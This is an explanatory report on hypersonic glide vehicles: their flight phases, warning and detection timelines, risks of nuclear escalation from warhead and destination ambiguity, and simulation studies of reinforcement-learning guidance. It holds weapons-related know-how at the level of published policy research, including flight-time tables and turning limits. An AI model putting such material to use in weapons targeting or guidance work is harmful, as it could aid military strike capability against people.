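# Machine-Learned Guidance for Hypersonic Glide Vehicles and the Risk of Nuclear Escalation

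## What hypersonic glide vehicles are and what they decide in flight

A hypersonic glide vehicle is an unpowered craft that launches on a rocket, separates from it, and then glides and manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5, or about a mile per second). Russia and China have deployed gliders, some of which carry or could carry nuclear warheads. By late November 2026 the US Army had its first battery of conventionally armed gliders ready, according to Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*. South Korea flew its first glide vehicle in October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea fires multiple ballistic missiles after SK's hypersonic weapon test* (2026).

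Computers steer all of these weapons. As far as outsiders can tell, engineers wrote most of the steering rules by hand. Researchers are now studying machine-learned guidance, in which a program derives the rules from data or simulated flights. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the program learns by trial and error which actions earn a higher score. Some strategists fear that such software would loosen human control in a nuclear crisis. Others expect little change because people would still decide whether to fire. Much of the disagreement is about which choices the software would make.

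### Boost, glide and descent

In the boost phase, a rocket accelerates the glider for a few minutes. The rocket is usually a ballistic missile carrying the glider in place of its ordinary warhead. Satellites can detect the launch as they can any ballistic missile launch. In many designs, the rocket climbs along a flatter path than a ballistic missile would and releases the glider at a lower altitude, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

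The glide phase begins when the vehicle re-enters the upper atmosphere, soon after the rocket burns out. Its shape produces lift, which holds it up, and it can turn by rolling to one side so that some of the lift points sideways. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, put the usual glide height at 40 to 50 kilometres. The vehicle has no engine, so it loses speed and height as it travels and with every turn. In the terminal phase it descends on the target, usually in well under two minutes.

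Long-range ballistic missiles are also hypersonic, reaching up to Mach 20, but gliders differ in when they can change course. A long-range ballistic missile releases its warheads about ten minutes after launch, and they then follow a predictable path. A manoeuvring re-entry vehicle flies the same arc through space but can steer once it is back in the air. Fetter and Sankaran note that it can shift its course by hundreds of kilometres, though only in the last minute or so. A glider re-enters the atmosphere much earlier and can make earlier and larger turns.

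A cruise missile has an engine running for most of its flight and behaves more like an aircraft. Most cruise missiles fly slower than sound or not much faster. Hypersonic ones use a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air flowing through it at supersonic speed. Russia's Tsirkon is a hypersonic cruise missile, and its Kinzhal is an air-launched ballistic missile that can manoeuvre. News reports often group both with gliders.

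Fetter and Sankaran list five uses for a glider's extra manoeuvrability: hitting a fixed target more accurately, hitting a target that has moved since launch, dodging interceptors, hiding the destination, and going around a country instead of over it. For example, a ballistic warhead fired from the continental United States at North Korea has to cross Russia, while a glider might not. They argue that manoeuvring re-entry vehicles have long been good enough for all of these uses except the detour, and that launching from a submarine in the right place could avoid the overflight anyway. They also cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that hypersonic weapons could cost a third more than ballistic missiles of the same range with manoeuvring re-entry vehicles. On this view, a glider extends an old ability over more of the flight, and much of what people say about clever gliders also applies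 to older missiles.

### Guidance, navigation and control

Any such weapon stays on course through navigation, guidance and control. Navigation estimates the vehicle's position, speed and orientation. Guidance uses that estimate to choose a path to the target, and control moves the flaps or other steering surfaces so that the vehicle follows it. The onboard computer repeats this cycle many times a second. Errors in one step carry into the next, so if the position estimate is wrong, even the best path calculated from it will lead the vehicle to the wrong place.

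Heat makes all three harder. The vehicle compresses the air in front of it, heating that air to thousands of degrees. The protective skin wears unevenly, which slightly changes the vehicle's shape, so its lift and drag differ from the values used by the control software. A camera or radar needs a window that can survive the heat without glowing or distorting the view. Engineers also have trouble reproducing these conditions on the ground. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025) quotes a 2014 study which found that no US facility could reproduce the combined airflow and heating at full scale, and for long enough, above Mach 8. Universities have opened new wind tunnels since, but designers still know the forces on a glider less well than those on an airliner, so any steering program, whether written by hand or learned, starts from a partly uncertain model.

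A missile can navigate without outside help by measuring its own acceleration and rotation and adding up the results from launch, but small instrument errors also add up, so its estimated position drifts. A constant error in measured acceleration produces a position error that grows roughly with the square of the time, so doubling the flight time makes the error about four times as large. A ballistic warhead coasts for most of its flight, and its accuracy depends largely on how well the missile placed it at release. Aerodynamic forces act on a glider for nearly its whole flight, so it has to keep measuring them.

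Satellite positioning signals can be used to correct the estimate, but they may not reach the vehicle. At the highest speeds, the hot air around the vehicle breaks up into charged particles, which can block or weaken radio waves, as happens when spacecraft return to Earth. An enemy can also jam the signals. For some of the flight, then, the vehicle may have only its own drifting estimate. Much of the appeal of machine learning is that, during these gaps, a learned program might compensate for forces that engineers modeled incorrectly, or match a poor sensor image to a stored one.

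### Four decisions under one word

"Autonomy" in missiles may refer to any of four decisions: whether to fire, what to hit, which route to take, and how to correct the final approach.

Whether to fire is a human decision. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Under current US doctrine, Fetter and Sankaran write, the United States may launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. Launch automation means that a machine makes or triggers the decision to fire. The Soviet Perimeter system, designed to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, came closest to it. Machine learning could influence the decision through software that interprets warning data for the people in charge. The program that steers a glider plays no part in the decision because it starts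 operating after launch.

Planners also choose a nuclear missile's target before launch, and the missile carries the target's coordinates. The United States built its nuclear-armed ballistic and cruise missiles so that they cannot receive information after launch, out of concern that an enemy might interfere with the updates or even divert the warhead. As a result, nobody can redirect such a missile when its target moves. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that destroying one mobile launcher by blanketing the area would take at least several and up to a dozen nuclear warheads if the launcher had to stay on a single road, and several dozen if it could choose among roads or leave them. Destroying it would take far fewer warheads if the weapon could find the launcher on arrival, which is the military case for letting software recognise targets.

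The argument against relying on recognition is that it can fail without any sign of failure. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force experiment, made public in 2021, with a program trained to spot a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When tested on several missiles seen from nearly overhead, the program was right about 25% of the time, but its estimated accuracy was 90%. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, and the sensor in that test was not on a glider. But a glider would have a worse view and only seconds to use it, and an enemy has good reason to hide in peacetime the decoys and camouflage it would use in war.

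A glider's route is determined partly before launch and partly in flight. Before launch, planners can set roughly where the glider should turn and which defences or countries it should avoid. In flight, the onboard computer adjusts the plan as winds, drag and heating differ from the forecast. A learned program might plan an entirely new path in moments, or respond to an interceptor that planners had not foreseen. A person would still have chosen the target, but the operators could no longer predict the vehicle's route.

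The weapon steers itself on its final approach because no operator could notice an error, judge it and send a correction in the time left, especially through a radio blackout. The Pershing II, a nuclear missile of the 1980s, already corrected its own descent by radar. Terminal autonomy is a weapon's ability to choose its path or its aim point in the terminal phase without a human or a fixed script. In its older form, the weapon homes on a stored aim point that a person chose. In a newer form, it compares several objects in view and heads for the one most likely to be the target, based on a description that may also fit the wrong object. If machine-learned guidance does weaken human control, it is more likely to do so during this selection than at the moment of firing.

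### Gliders in service and in testing

| Country | Weapon | Status in late 2026 | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Avangard | Deployed since December 2019 | Nuclear |
| China | DF-17 | Deployed | Uncertain |
| China | DF-27 | Flight-tested; extent of deployment unclear | Uncertain |
| United States | Army Dark Eagle | First battery fielded | Conventional |
| United States | Navy Conventional Prompt Strike | Flight-tested; Navy fitting it to ships | Conventional |
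| North Korea | Hwasong-16 Na and other types | Flight-tested | Uncertain |
| South Korea | First test vehicle | Flight-tested in October 2026 | Conventional |

Russia's Avangard glider is launched on the SS-19, an old intercontinental missile that can carry six ordinary nuclear warheads but reportedly carries only one when fitted with a glider. Russia flew Avangard successfully twice in 2016 and once in 2018, with a failure in between, and said in December 2019 that the first two missiles were active. Russia says Avangard is meant to get through American missile defences in retaliation. The Congressional Research Service notes that some US analysts think Russia could also use it to strike critical targets quickly at the start of a war, while others expect Russia to have too few to add much to its arsenal.

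China's DF-17 is a medium-range missile that can reach 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres. *Assessing the Dangers*, a study for the Arms Control Association (Klare, 2023), describes its glider as able to carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so the missile's payload is uncertain. Less is publicly known about the longer-range DF-27. The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese forces place it in a class that reaches 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres and treat a glider as one possible payload. A former head of US Northern Command seemed to confirm that the intercontinental DF-41 could carry a nuclear-capable glider. China has also reportedly tested a glider that a rocket first put into orbit.

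The US Army and Navy share one glider design, the Common Hypersonic Glide Body. Judson reported in *US Army's first hypersonic battery to be fully equipped by December* (2025) that a Dark Eagle battery has four launchers and a full load of eight missiles. The Navy plans to put the same glider on Zumwalt-class destroyers and Virginia-class submarines. The United States is not known to be developing a nuclear glider, and relying on conventional warheads makes the engineering harder because they must land closer to their targets. The physicist James Acton has testified that a nuclear glider would still be effective if it were 10 or even 100 times less accurate than a conventional one, because its larger blast compensates for the miss. Conventional gliders therefore need precise terminal guidance most, while a nuclear glider has more to gain from getting past defences.

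North Korea's weapons are the hardest to classify because most of the labels come from Pyongyang. It has presented the Hwasong-16 Na as an intermediate-range missile with a gliding warhead. ABC News' *North Korea touts new weapons system described as hypersonic* (2026) relied on official photographs to identify the missile in a September report. Kim Jong Un has linked such launches to nuclear deterrence, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's Kim oversees hypersonic missile launch, calls for bolstering war deterrent* (2026). New Vision's *North Korea's Kim oversaw launch of missile that uses AI* (2026) reported that state media said artificial intelligence had adjusted the missile's path in an October 2026 test, and that Seoul said it could have intercepted the missile.

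### Survival, retaliation and misreading

Counterforce means attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems. One example would be a strike on the 400 silos that hold American land-based missiles. Fetter and Sankaran point out that Russia or China would need hundreds of intercontinental gliders to threaten most of these silos. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A submarine at sea provides this capability if it can still fire after the silos are destroyed.

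Retaliation depends on two kinds of survival, and writers call both "survivability". The weapon first has to survive the attack on the ground or at sea, and hiding, hardening and moving the launchers help with this. After launch it has to survive the other side's defences, and better guidance helps only with this second kind. Suppose a country has 100 warheads, an attack destroys 80 before launch, and defences stop half of the rest, so ten arrive. Even perfect evasion would raise that number only to 20, because the other 80 were destroyed before launch.

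Gliders do have an advantage in flight. The American interceptors that protect large areas find their targets by heat, in space, and cannot work below about 100 kilometres. Gliders fly well below that. Lower-altitude interceptors exist, but each battery protects only a small area, and Acton has said that covering the continental United States would take an unaffordable number of them. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that nuclear gliders should strengthen confidence in retaliation and so make nuclear war less likely.

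That conclusion is less convincing for conventional gliders aimed at an opponent's launchers. General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, has said that hypersonic weapons could strike distant, defended or time-critical threats, and the Congressional Research Service lists road-mobile missiles as an example. Some analysts think China builds gliders partly because American ones could threaten its nuclear arsenal on the ground. Gliders can therefore threaten an opponent's weapons before launch as well as help a country's own weapons get past defenses.

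Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows because one side misreads an act that was not meant to widen it. In the standard case, described by Klare, one side uses hypersonic missiles against radars and command posts early in a conventional war. The other side mistakes this for the start of a nuclear first strike and fires its own nuclear weapons while it still can. The mistake is easier to make because the major powers use some of the same warning and communication systems for conventional and nuclear forces, which Acton calls "entanglement".

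Warhead ambiguity, a defender's uncertainty about whether a weapon is nuclear or conventional, can lead to the same mistake. The United States once planned to put conventional warheads on some of its submarine-launched Trident missiles, which normally carry nuclear ones. It dropped the plan because another country might have mistaken a conventional Trident for a nuclear attack.

Destination ambiguity is a defender's uncertainty about where an incoming weapon will land. In Fetter and Sankaran's example, one country sends a few gliders against an isolated industrial site to show resolve, and the other detects them and concludes that they are heading for a command centre or a nearby city. A defender can tell where an ordinary ballistic warhead will land 10 to 20 minutes before it arrives, but may not be able to do so for a glider. Bombers and cruise missiles create the same uncertainty, though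 they are much slower. Fetter and Sankaran add that this uncertainty is dangerous only if the defender intends to retaliate before the weapons land, and that it might even give leaders a reason to wait.

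## Calculations of flight, detection and warning time

How long a defender remains unsure of a glider's target depends on how fast the glider flies, how far it can turn and how early sensors detect it. Governments keep their gliders' performance secret, but outsiders can calculate the limits that drag, heat and the curve of the Earth place on every glider. The best-known calculations come from David Wright of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Cameron Tracy, who worked at the Union of Concerned Scientists when their first paper on gliders appeared. They conclude that gliders improve on older missiles much less than officials have said. Other researchers have used similar methods to study whether a country under attack would have time to assess the attack.

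### A model built on two test flights

The United States flew an experimental glider, the Hypersonic Technology Vehicle 2 (HTV-2), in 2010 and 2011. Engineers hoped it would glide at around Mach 20 for thousands of kilometres. Controllers lost contact with it on both flights, but only after it had sent back some data. Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, used Defense Department data from the tests to estimate the vehicle's lift-to-drag ratio. A glider with a higher ratio flies farther and keeps more of its speed. The HTV-2's ratio was lower than its designers had planned.

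Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, built a computer model around that estimate. The model calculates the forces on the glider, moves it forward a short step, and repeats the calculation until the glider reaches the ground. It also calculates how hot the glider's surface would become and how much infrared light it would give off. For a fair comparison, they modeled a ballistic warhead of the same weight on the same rocket.

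They checked the results against earlier work. Their estimate of the glider's range came within 2% of Acton's, and their infrared figures were within about 8% of a Chinese group's. The agreement with Acton shows mainly that the arithmetic is sound, because both estimates rest on the same two flights. The infrared comparison is a better test, since the Chinese group used a different method. The model describes an American prototype, so it applies to Russian or Chinese gliders only as far as they resemble that prototype.

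### Speed and turning

A ballistic missile usually flies a high arc, which takes the least energy for a given distance. It can also fly a depressed trajectory, a lower, flatter arc that is shorter and takes less time. Tracy and Wright found that over intercontinental distances a glider would arrive a little sooner than a missile on the high arc but later than one on the flat arc. The glider takes the shortest path of the three, but air resistance slows it for most of the trip. In one run of the model, the glider lost half its speed over 6,000 kilometres of gliding.

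Fetter, Thies and Mizin (2024) converted these results into flight times in *Hypersonic Glide Vehicles*. They wrote for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of German, American and Russian arms control specialists. At a range of 6,000 kilometres, a glider would take about 19 minutes and a missile on the high arc about 25. At 8,500 kilometres, the times would be 28 and 31 minutes. The glider's lead shrinks at the longer range because drag has more time to slow it. A missile on the flat arc would arrive two to four minutes before the glider.

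On the flat arc, the rocket has to reach a higher speed and can carry less. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026), a study of weapons that fly part of an orbit before coming down, gives calculated flight times to Washington from the nearest Russian missile field. A warhead would take about 30 minutes on the high arc and 21 on the flat one, with about a fifth less payload on the flat arc. A country that wanted to shorten an opponent's warning could therefore have done so decades ago without a glider.

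In 2019 a senator asked General Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, how long a Russian hypersonic weapon would take to reach the United States. Hyten answered that a ballistic missile took roughly 30 minutes and that a hypersonic weapon could take half as long, depending on its design and where it was launched from. Tracy and Wright call the comparison misleading, because 15 minutes is possible only from a launch point much closer to the United States, and a ballistic missile fired from there would arrive just as quickly. Many people who repeated Hyten's figure left out what he said about the launch point.

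Tracy and Wright agree that gliders can turn a long way in mid-flight, by thousands of kilometres if they start early enough, but every turn reduces their speed and height. Wright and Tracy (2023) calculated these losses for shorter-range gliders in their second paper, *Hypersonic Weapons: Vulnerability to Missile Defenses and Comparison to MaRVs*. In one case, moving about 100 kilometres to the side and then returning to the original heading cut the distance a glider could travel from about 985 kilometres to 565. A glider that weaves to confuse a defender therefore cannot reach many of the targets that would otherwise be in range.

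### What satellites and radars can detect

Since the 1970s, the United States has watched for missile launches with satellites that detect infrared light from rocket exhaust, so a glider's launch is as visible as a ballistic missile's. After launch, a ballistic warhead coasting through space is cold, while a glider's skin heats to well over a thousand degrees and glows in the infrared.

Tracy and Wright compared that glow with what two generations of American satellites can detect. They estimated that the older satellites, the Defense Support Program, would detect a long-range glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, or about three quarters of its maximum range. The newer Space-Based Infrared System would detect it for nearly the whole glide.

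These results depend on how sensitive the satellites are, which the US government does not publish in full. For the older satellites, Tracy and Wright used a threshold that physicists had inferred from the detection of Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. For the newer ones, they used the characteristics of a similar hypothetical system from a 2004 study by the American Physical Society. They also assumed that the satellite looks straight down at the glider. The calculated glow is far above the threshold assumed for the newer satellites for most of the flight, so a moderate error would not change the conclusion for them, but the margin for the older satellites is much smaller.

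In 2020 the Pentagon's head of research and engineering said that hypersonic weapons were at least 20 times dimmer than the targets U.S. satellites could track, and that the country needed new sensors. Tracy and Wright reply that he was comparing a glider with rocket exhaust, and that what matters is whether the glider is bright enough to detect. They are right about warning, but interception is harder because it requires far more precise knowledge of the target's position. In their 2023 paper, Wright and Tracy acknowledge that satellite data might provide warning without being good enough to guide interceptors, which leaves a case for the new satellites.

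Near the end of a very long flight, the glider may become too slow and cool for the satellites to detect, but by then it has little speed left for turning. Tracy and Wright calculated that after the newer satellites could no longer detect it, a glider could still travel about 200 kilometres to the side and 400 kilometres forward, threatening a region about the size of Pennsylvania.

Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides low, distant objects from ground radars. Wright and Fetter estimate that these radars can detect a long-range ballistic warhead from 4,000 to 5,000 kilometres away because it climbs so high. An object at an altitude of 120 kilometres would be detectable at perhaps 1,000 kilometres. Gliders fly even lower, and Wright and Tracy estimate a detection distance of about 500 kilometres for them.

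A country with both warning satellites and radar would detect a glider early by satellite and late by radar, while a country with only radar would have a few minutes' notice at most. In 2021 Tracy and Wright described China as still developing its warning satellites, reportedly with Russian help, and most countries have none of their own. So the finding that gliders barely change warning time applies much more to the United States and Russia than to other countries.

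### Defences and the older alternative

Wright and Tracy also looked at interceptors that work at lower altitudes, such as the American Patriot. Both the interceptor and its target steer by pushing against the air, and the interceptor has to turn harder than the target to hit it. Speed matters most because the force available for turning grows with the square of speed. A glider has usually lost much of its speed by the time it dives, and Wright and Tracy conclude that the best current interceptors could probably hit the slower gliders.

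To get past defences, the vehicle therefore has to stay well above Mach 5 throughout its glide, which requires a larger rocket or a shorter range. Each interceptor battery protects an area only a few tens of kilometres in radius, so the finding matters for defending an airfield or a ship but hardly at all for defending a country. Wright and Tracy used public estimates of one American interceptor and one type of glider to calculate whether an interception was physically feasible. They did not estimate how often it would succeed in combat.

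Wright and Tracy then asked whether an older weapon, the manoeuvring re-entry vehicle, could do the main things that leaders of the US programme had given as reasons for building gliders: striking quickly from far away, hitting targets precisely, changing targets in flight, and evading or destroying defences. Like Fetter and Sankaran, they found that it could do all of these. It spends less time in the atmosphere than a glider, so it keeps more of its speed and needs to survive its worst heating only briefly. Over 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres, the slower kind of glider would take about 30% longer to arrive.

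This comparison depends on how much each vehicle weighs. If both weigh the same, a slower glider can fly up to 50% farther than a manoeuvring re-entry vehicle with the same total launch weight. Wright and Tracy argue that a re-entry vehicle could be lighter because it needs less heat protection, which would reduce or eliminate the glider's advantage. Their argument is plausible, and the United States tested a very light re-entry vehicle in the 2000s, but nobody has built the exact pair of weapons they compare.

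The two types are also closely related. The glider that the US Army and Navy share derives from a manoeuvring re-entry vehicle that American engineers first designed in the late 1970s. But only the glider can fly long distances beneath the interceptors that work in space, which Tracy and Wright consider a likely reason for the Russian and Chinese programmes. A later paper, *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* (Wright and Tracy, 2025), covers the versions with engines.

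### Those who rate gliders higher

Few of the replies dispute the physics. Lingel (2025) calls hypersonic weapons "a significant evolution in military technology" and describes them as hard to detect, track and intercept with current defences. Tracy and Wright also call gliders an evolution, so the disagreement is partly about how much an evolution can matter. Lingel also considers the defensive system as a whole. Its satellites, radars and interceptors have to pass a moving target from one to the next, so a glider could get through even if it were visible to each sensor in turn.

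*The Operational and Strategic Ramifications of Hypersonic Weapons* (Kaushal, 2025) makes a stronger objection, that a weapon can have important consequences without being unique. Kaushal, of the Royal United Services Institute, regards hypersonic weapons as one sign of a wider shift towards weapons that exploit the gaps between existing air and missile defences, make radar tracking harder and reduce warning time. On this view, showing that a manoeuvring re-entry vehicle could do the same thing does not reassure the defender, who now has to deal with both. Wright and Tracy's comparison is therefore more useful for deciding which weapons to buy than for judging how much of a threat they pose.

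Some of the advocates have a stake in the answer. In *The imperative for hypersonic strike weapons and counterhypersonic defenses*, White (2026) calls for the United States to have both hypersonic weapons and defences against them. White led the Pentagon's hypersonics work from 2018 to 2023, and the Atlantic Council's *Hypersonic Capabilities Task Force Key Takeaways* (2026) disclosed that his consulting firm's clients include Lockheed Martin and GE Aerospace, which make hypersonic systems. Tracy and Wright argue that Pentagon officials shaped public beliefs about gliders to win funding. They show that two official statements were misleading, but not why the officials made them. The Union of Concerned Scientists also has a stake, since it campaigns for arms control. Readers can check the calculations without knowing anyone's motives, which is a good reason to give them more weight than the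 testimony.

### Waiting for radar

Fetter and his co-authors accept most of Tracy and Wright's findings. They write that much of the alarm about gliders is unwarranted and that gliders should not make nuclear forces less likely to survive. But they think gliders raise the risk of inadvertent escalation, partly because radar detects them so late.

The delay matters because the United States requires both satellite and radar detection before a launch under attack. Planners call this requirement "dual phenomenology". The reasoning is that sensors that work on different physical principles are unlikely to make the same mistake. Fetter and colleagues calculated how late radar detection would change the timetable. Their example is an attack from a Russian missile base at Dombarovsky on the silos around Minot, North Dakota. The flight path passes almost directly over an American radar in Greenland.

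| Minutes after launch | Ballistic warhead, high arc | Glider |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Radar detects the weapon | 9 | 18 |
| Last chance to order a US launch | 23 | 20 |
| Weapon arrives | 32 | 29 |
| **Time to decide after radar confirmation** | **14** | **2** |

Nine of the twelve lost minutes come from the late radar detection, and the other three from the glider's earlier arrival. The route over Greenland is the best case for the defender, so radar would confirm the attack later on other routes.

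Officers would have known about the attack for much longer than two minutes. Wright and Fetter describe the American procedure for a ballistic attack, in which officers notify the president between four and nine minutes after launch if they have at least medium confidence in the satellite warning. On that schedule, a president facing gliders would have at least 11 minutes to consult advisers before the last chance to order a launch, though for most of that time the warning would come from satellites alone. Tracy and Wright find little change in warning time and Fetter and colleagues find a large one, but they can both be right because Tracy and Wright measure from the moment satellites detect the launch, while Fetter and colleagues measure from radar confirmation.

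Fetter and colleagues are unsure how much the delay matters. Neither Russia nor China is known to have the hundreds of long-range gliders it would need to threaten most American silos. If either had them, the United States could restore most of the lost time by dropping the radar requirement and relying on satellites to detect the launch and then the hot glider. But infrared sensors would supply both signals, so the second would be a weaker check on the first than radar is now.

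Wright and Fetter reach a similar judgement about low-flying orbital weapons, which also delay radar confirmation. They find that the shorter timetable would make retaliation harder to organise, but would leave enough time that an attacker could not count on preventing it. They are more worried about warning times below ten minutes, because the president might then be unable to leave Washington or order a response.

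### How destination ambiguity shrinks

The other danger Fetter and colleagues describe is destination ambiguity, meaning that the defender cannot tell where a glider is heading. The defender might fear for its missile launchers and fire its missiles before the glider arrives. Or it might think the glider is heading for its warning radars, expect a larger attack to follow, and strike back to limit the damage. Fetter and colleagues add that the price of gliders increases the danger, because the defender may assume that nobody would use such an expensive weapon on a minor target.

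A simple example, using round numbers that do not describe any real weapon, shows how the uncertainty changes during the flight. Suppose a glider averages 3 kilometres per second, covering 1,800 kilometres in 10 minutes, and can still veer up to 15 degrees to either side of its present course and then fly straight. Its landing point could lie to either side of that course by up to about 0.27 times the distance it has left to travel.

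| Distance to go | Time left | Possible shift to either side |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 km | 10 minutes | about 480 km |
| 1,000 km | 5.6 minutes | about 270 km |
| 500 km | 2.8 minutes | about 130 km |
| 100 km | 33 seconds | about 27 km |

When the glider has 1,000 kilometres left to fly, its possible landing points span a band about 540 kilometres wide, which could include a capital, an air base and a field of missile silos. At 100 kilometres, the band is about 54 kilometres wide, and the defender can rule out nearly everything outside it. A real glider slows down, can land short, and may be able to turn more or less than 15 degrees, so the true region has a more complicated shape, but it still shrinks as the glider approaches. The destination is therefore least ambiguous in the terminal phase, when the defender has the least time to respond.

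The example also shows limits on what machine-learned guidance could change. Lift, drag and remaining speed determine how far a glider can turn, and no steering program can make it turn further. A better program might use more of that range, or choose a path that operators had not planned. But a cautious defender already has to assume that the glider could land anywhere within its reach. Software that picks a new aim point in the last 30 seconds would choose among places a few tens of kilometres apart. That choice could matter enormously to the people living there, but it would add little to the uncertainty that leaders faced ten minutes earlier.

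### Sanchez's test of the misreading problem

Eli Sanchez did a far more detailed version of this calculation for his doctoral thesis at MIT, completed in the same month as the Deep Cuts brief. Experts had long called hypersonic weapons destabilising, but Sanchez said most of their reasons were speculative, according to MIT NSE's *Eli Sanchez*, a profile by the university's nuclear engineering department. He modelled the flights of weapons with different characteristics and measured each one's "area of ambiguity", the region where it might land. This let him assess whether a defender might reasonably mistake an ordinary attack for something worse.

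Sanchez, in *Conventional Precision-Guided Hypersonic Weapons*, considered several such mistakes. A country might believe that an attack on its conventional forces was aimed at its nuclear weapons, or that it was a decapitating strike, meant to kill its leaders before they could respond. A neighbouring country might also think it was the target. Sanchez found all of these mistakes highly plausible in many scenarios if the defender could not reliably detect and track the weapons.

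However, Sanchez concludes that the risk of inadvertent escalation "may be very low in most cases" if the defender can reliably detect gliders near its most valuable sites, such as nuclear bases and the places where its leaders work. The defender only needs to know whether a glider is approaching one of these few sites, so it does not have to track the glider all the way from launch. A glider that has already passed or turned away from a missile base can no longer hit it. Sanchez judges that the leading nuclear powers could easily provide this coverage.

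He makes an exception for gliders flying at about Mach 15 or faster. If leaders believed such a glider might carry a nuclear warhead, they could still plausibly mistake it for a decapitating strike, however good their sensors were. The reason is probably speed, since Mach 15 is roughly 4.5 kilometres per second and a weapon at that speed covers 500 kilometres in less than two minutes. Leaders who waited for its course to rule out the capital would lose their chance to leave.

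Sanchez recommends that countries keep hypersonic weapons out of zones around their opponents' capitals, arm these weapons only with conventional warheads, and not use gliders faster than Mach 15 in conventional wars. Each proposal would remove one condition for the mistake he describes.

Sanchez's conclusion looks more reassuring than that of Fetter and colleagues, but much of the difference comes from when leaders have to decide. His result depends on information that arrives late in the flight. In the Deep Cuts timetable, the president has to order a launch nine minutes before the weapons arrive, when the illustrative glider would be 1,620 kilometres away and could shift more than 400 kilometres to either side. Near-site detection would come too late to help with that decision.

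An American president who detected only a few gliders could let that deadline pass and see where they landed, because most of the silos and the submarines at sea would survive. A country with fewer missiles and no submarines on patrol would be less able to wait, and it might be right to fear that the gliders could destroy its silos. Sanchez (2025), in *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons*, found that conventional American gliders could destroy missile silos about as well as nuclear ballistic missiles can, if they are as accurate as their designers intend. Good detection near the silos would show that country where the gliders were going, but if they were heading for the silos, it would confirm the attack the country feared.

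### Secret performance and human behaviour

All of these calculations use public data, and weapons in service may perform differently. *Hypersonic Weapons-Part 1*, an early version of Wright and Tracy (2023), notes that the capabilities of Russia's Avangard are not known. A newer glider with a higher lift-to-drag ratio would fly farther and keep more speed than Wright and Tracy's model predicts, although heat on its leading edges may limit how much designers can raise that ratio. They also think the model may overstate the performance of the glider that the US Army and Navy share. Air University (2026), the US Air Force's teaching and research centre, says critical questions remain about the performance of China's DF-17 after years of publicised tests.

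The calculations also assume that the warning system is working. Sanchez's estimate of low risk depends on reliable detection, and an attacker in a conventional war might target the radars that provide it. Jamming, damaged communications or an overloaded command centre would all make warning worse than the physics implies. Secret improvements could make it better, as could the new satellites the United States has been developing to track gliders. Neither Tracy and Wright's estimates nor the Deep Cuts timetable includes those satellites.

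None of the models can calculate what leaders would do with the warning time they have. Given the same ten minutes, one president might wait and another might fire, depending on the crisis, the advice in the room and what each believed about the enemy. Air University's list of research questions still includes whether hypersonic weapons shorten decisions enough to make nuclear use more likely. The formal rules for launching are also only partly public. Fetter and colleagues assume that Russia, like the United States, can launch its missiles on warning of an attack, but they do not know whether it waits for radar to confirm what its satellites detect. If Russia does not wait, gliders would reduce its decision time only slightly, but it would also lack a second check against a false alarm.

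## Computer simulations of machine-learned guidance

A guidance program chooses the glider's turns within physical limits. Almost all the public evidence about learned guidance for hypersonic vehicles comes from computer simulations. Researchers can simulate thousands of flights, vary the airflow or the damage, and compare two programs under identical conditions. They also decide what the opponent does and what the sensors detect, and the results depend heavily on those choices.

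### Fixed routes, written rules and learned rules

The simplest way to guide a glider is to store a route before launch and have the onboard computer steer back to it whenever the glider drifts. The operators know roughly where the weapon will fly, but the route doesn't account for anything that happens after launch.

Conventional guidance is more flexible. Engineers write a rule that converts the vehicle's estimated position and speed into a steering command. Some programs also calculate a new best path on board, which can take more computing power than a small vehicle carries. In either case, an engineer can trace a strange command back to the part of the rule that produced it.

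With reinforcement learning, engineers write a simulator and a way to score flights instead of writing the steering rule themselves. The program starts by steering almost at random. The training software scores the simulated flights and adjusts the program's internal numbers to make actions that led to good scores more likely. After a great many flights, those numbers work as a steering rule that people can't easily read. Engineers usually freeze the numbers before loading the program into a vehicle, so it need not learn in flight. It can react quickly because most of the computing happens before the flight.

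### What researchers hope to gain

Researchers hope a learned program will cope better when the air or the vehicle does not behave as expected. To train it for this, they can vary the simulated airflow, wear and damage between practice flights. Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, summarises an earlier study of this kind on gliders, in which the learned program adapted to uncertain aerodynamics and to faults in the sensors or steering surfaces. When conditions departed from the plan, it did better than a conventional controller that followed a precalculated path.

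Researchers also hope that learned software could help a glider navigate without satellites, but none of the 2026 steering studies described below tests this over a long glide. They also want a program that can replan a route quickly, which is one aim of work at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

Rastgoftar mentions another program that assigns hypersonic weapons to targets in real time. Its assignments were close to optimal, and it made them orders of magnitude faster than the conventional method. Unlike the other programs, it chooses each weapon's target, a decision that planners of nuclear strikes now make before launch.

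Heat and load limits are particularly difficult for reinforcement learning because the program learns by making mistakes, and at hypersonic speed a brief mistake can destroy the vehicle. Lowering the score for overheating discourages it but doesn't rule it out. Rastgoftar instead removes dangerous actions before learning begins. A calculation goes through the possible flight conditions and excludes every action that would break a limit, as well as actions that are harmless at first but lead to a condition from which the vehicle could no longer avoid breaking one. The program then learns using only the remaining actions.

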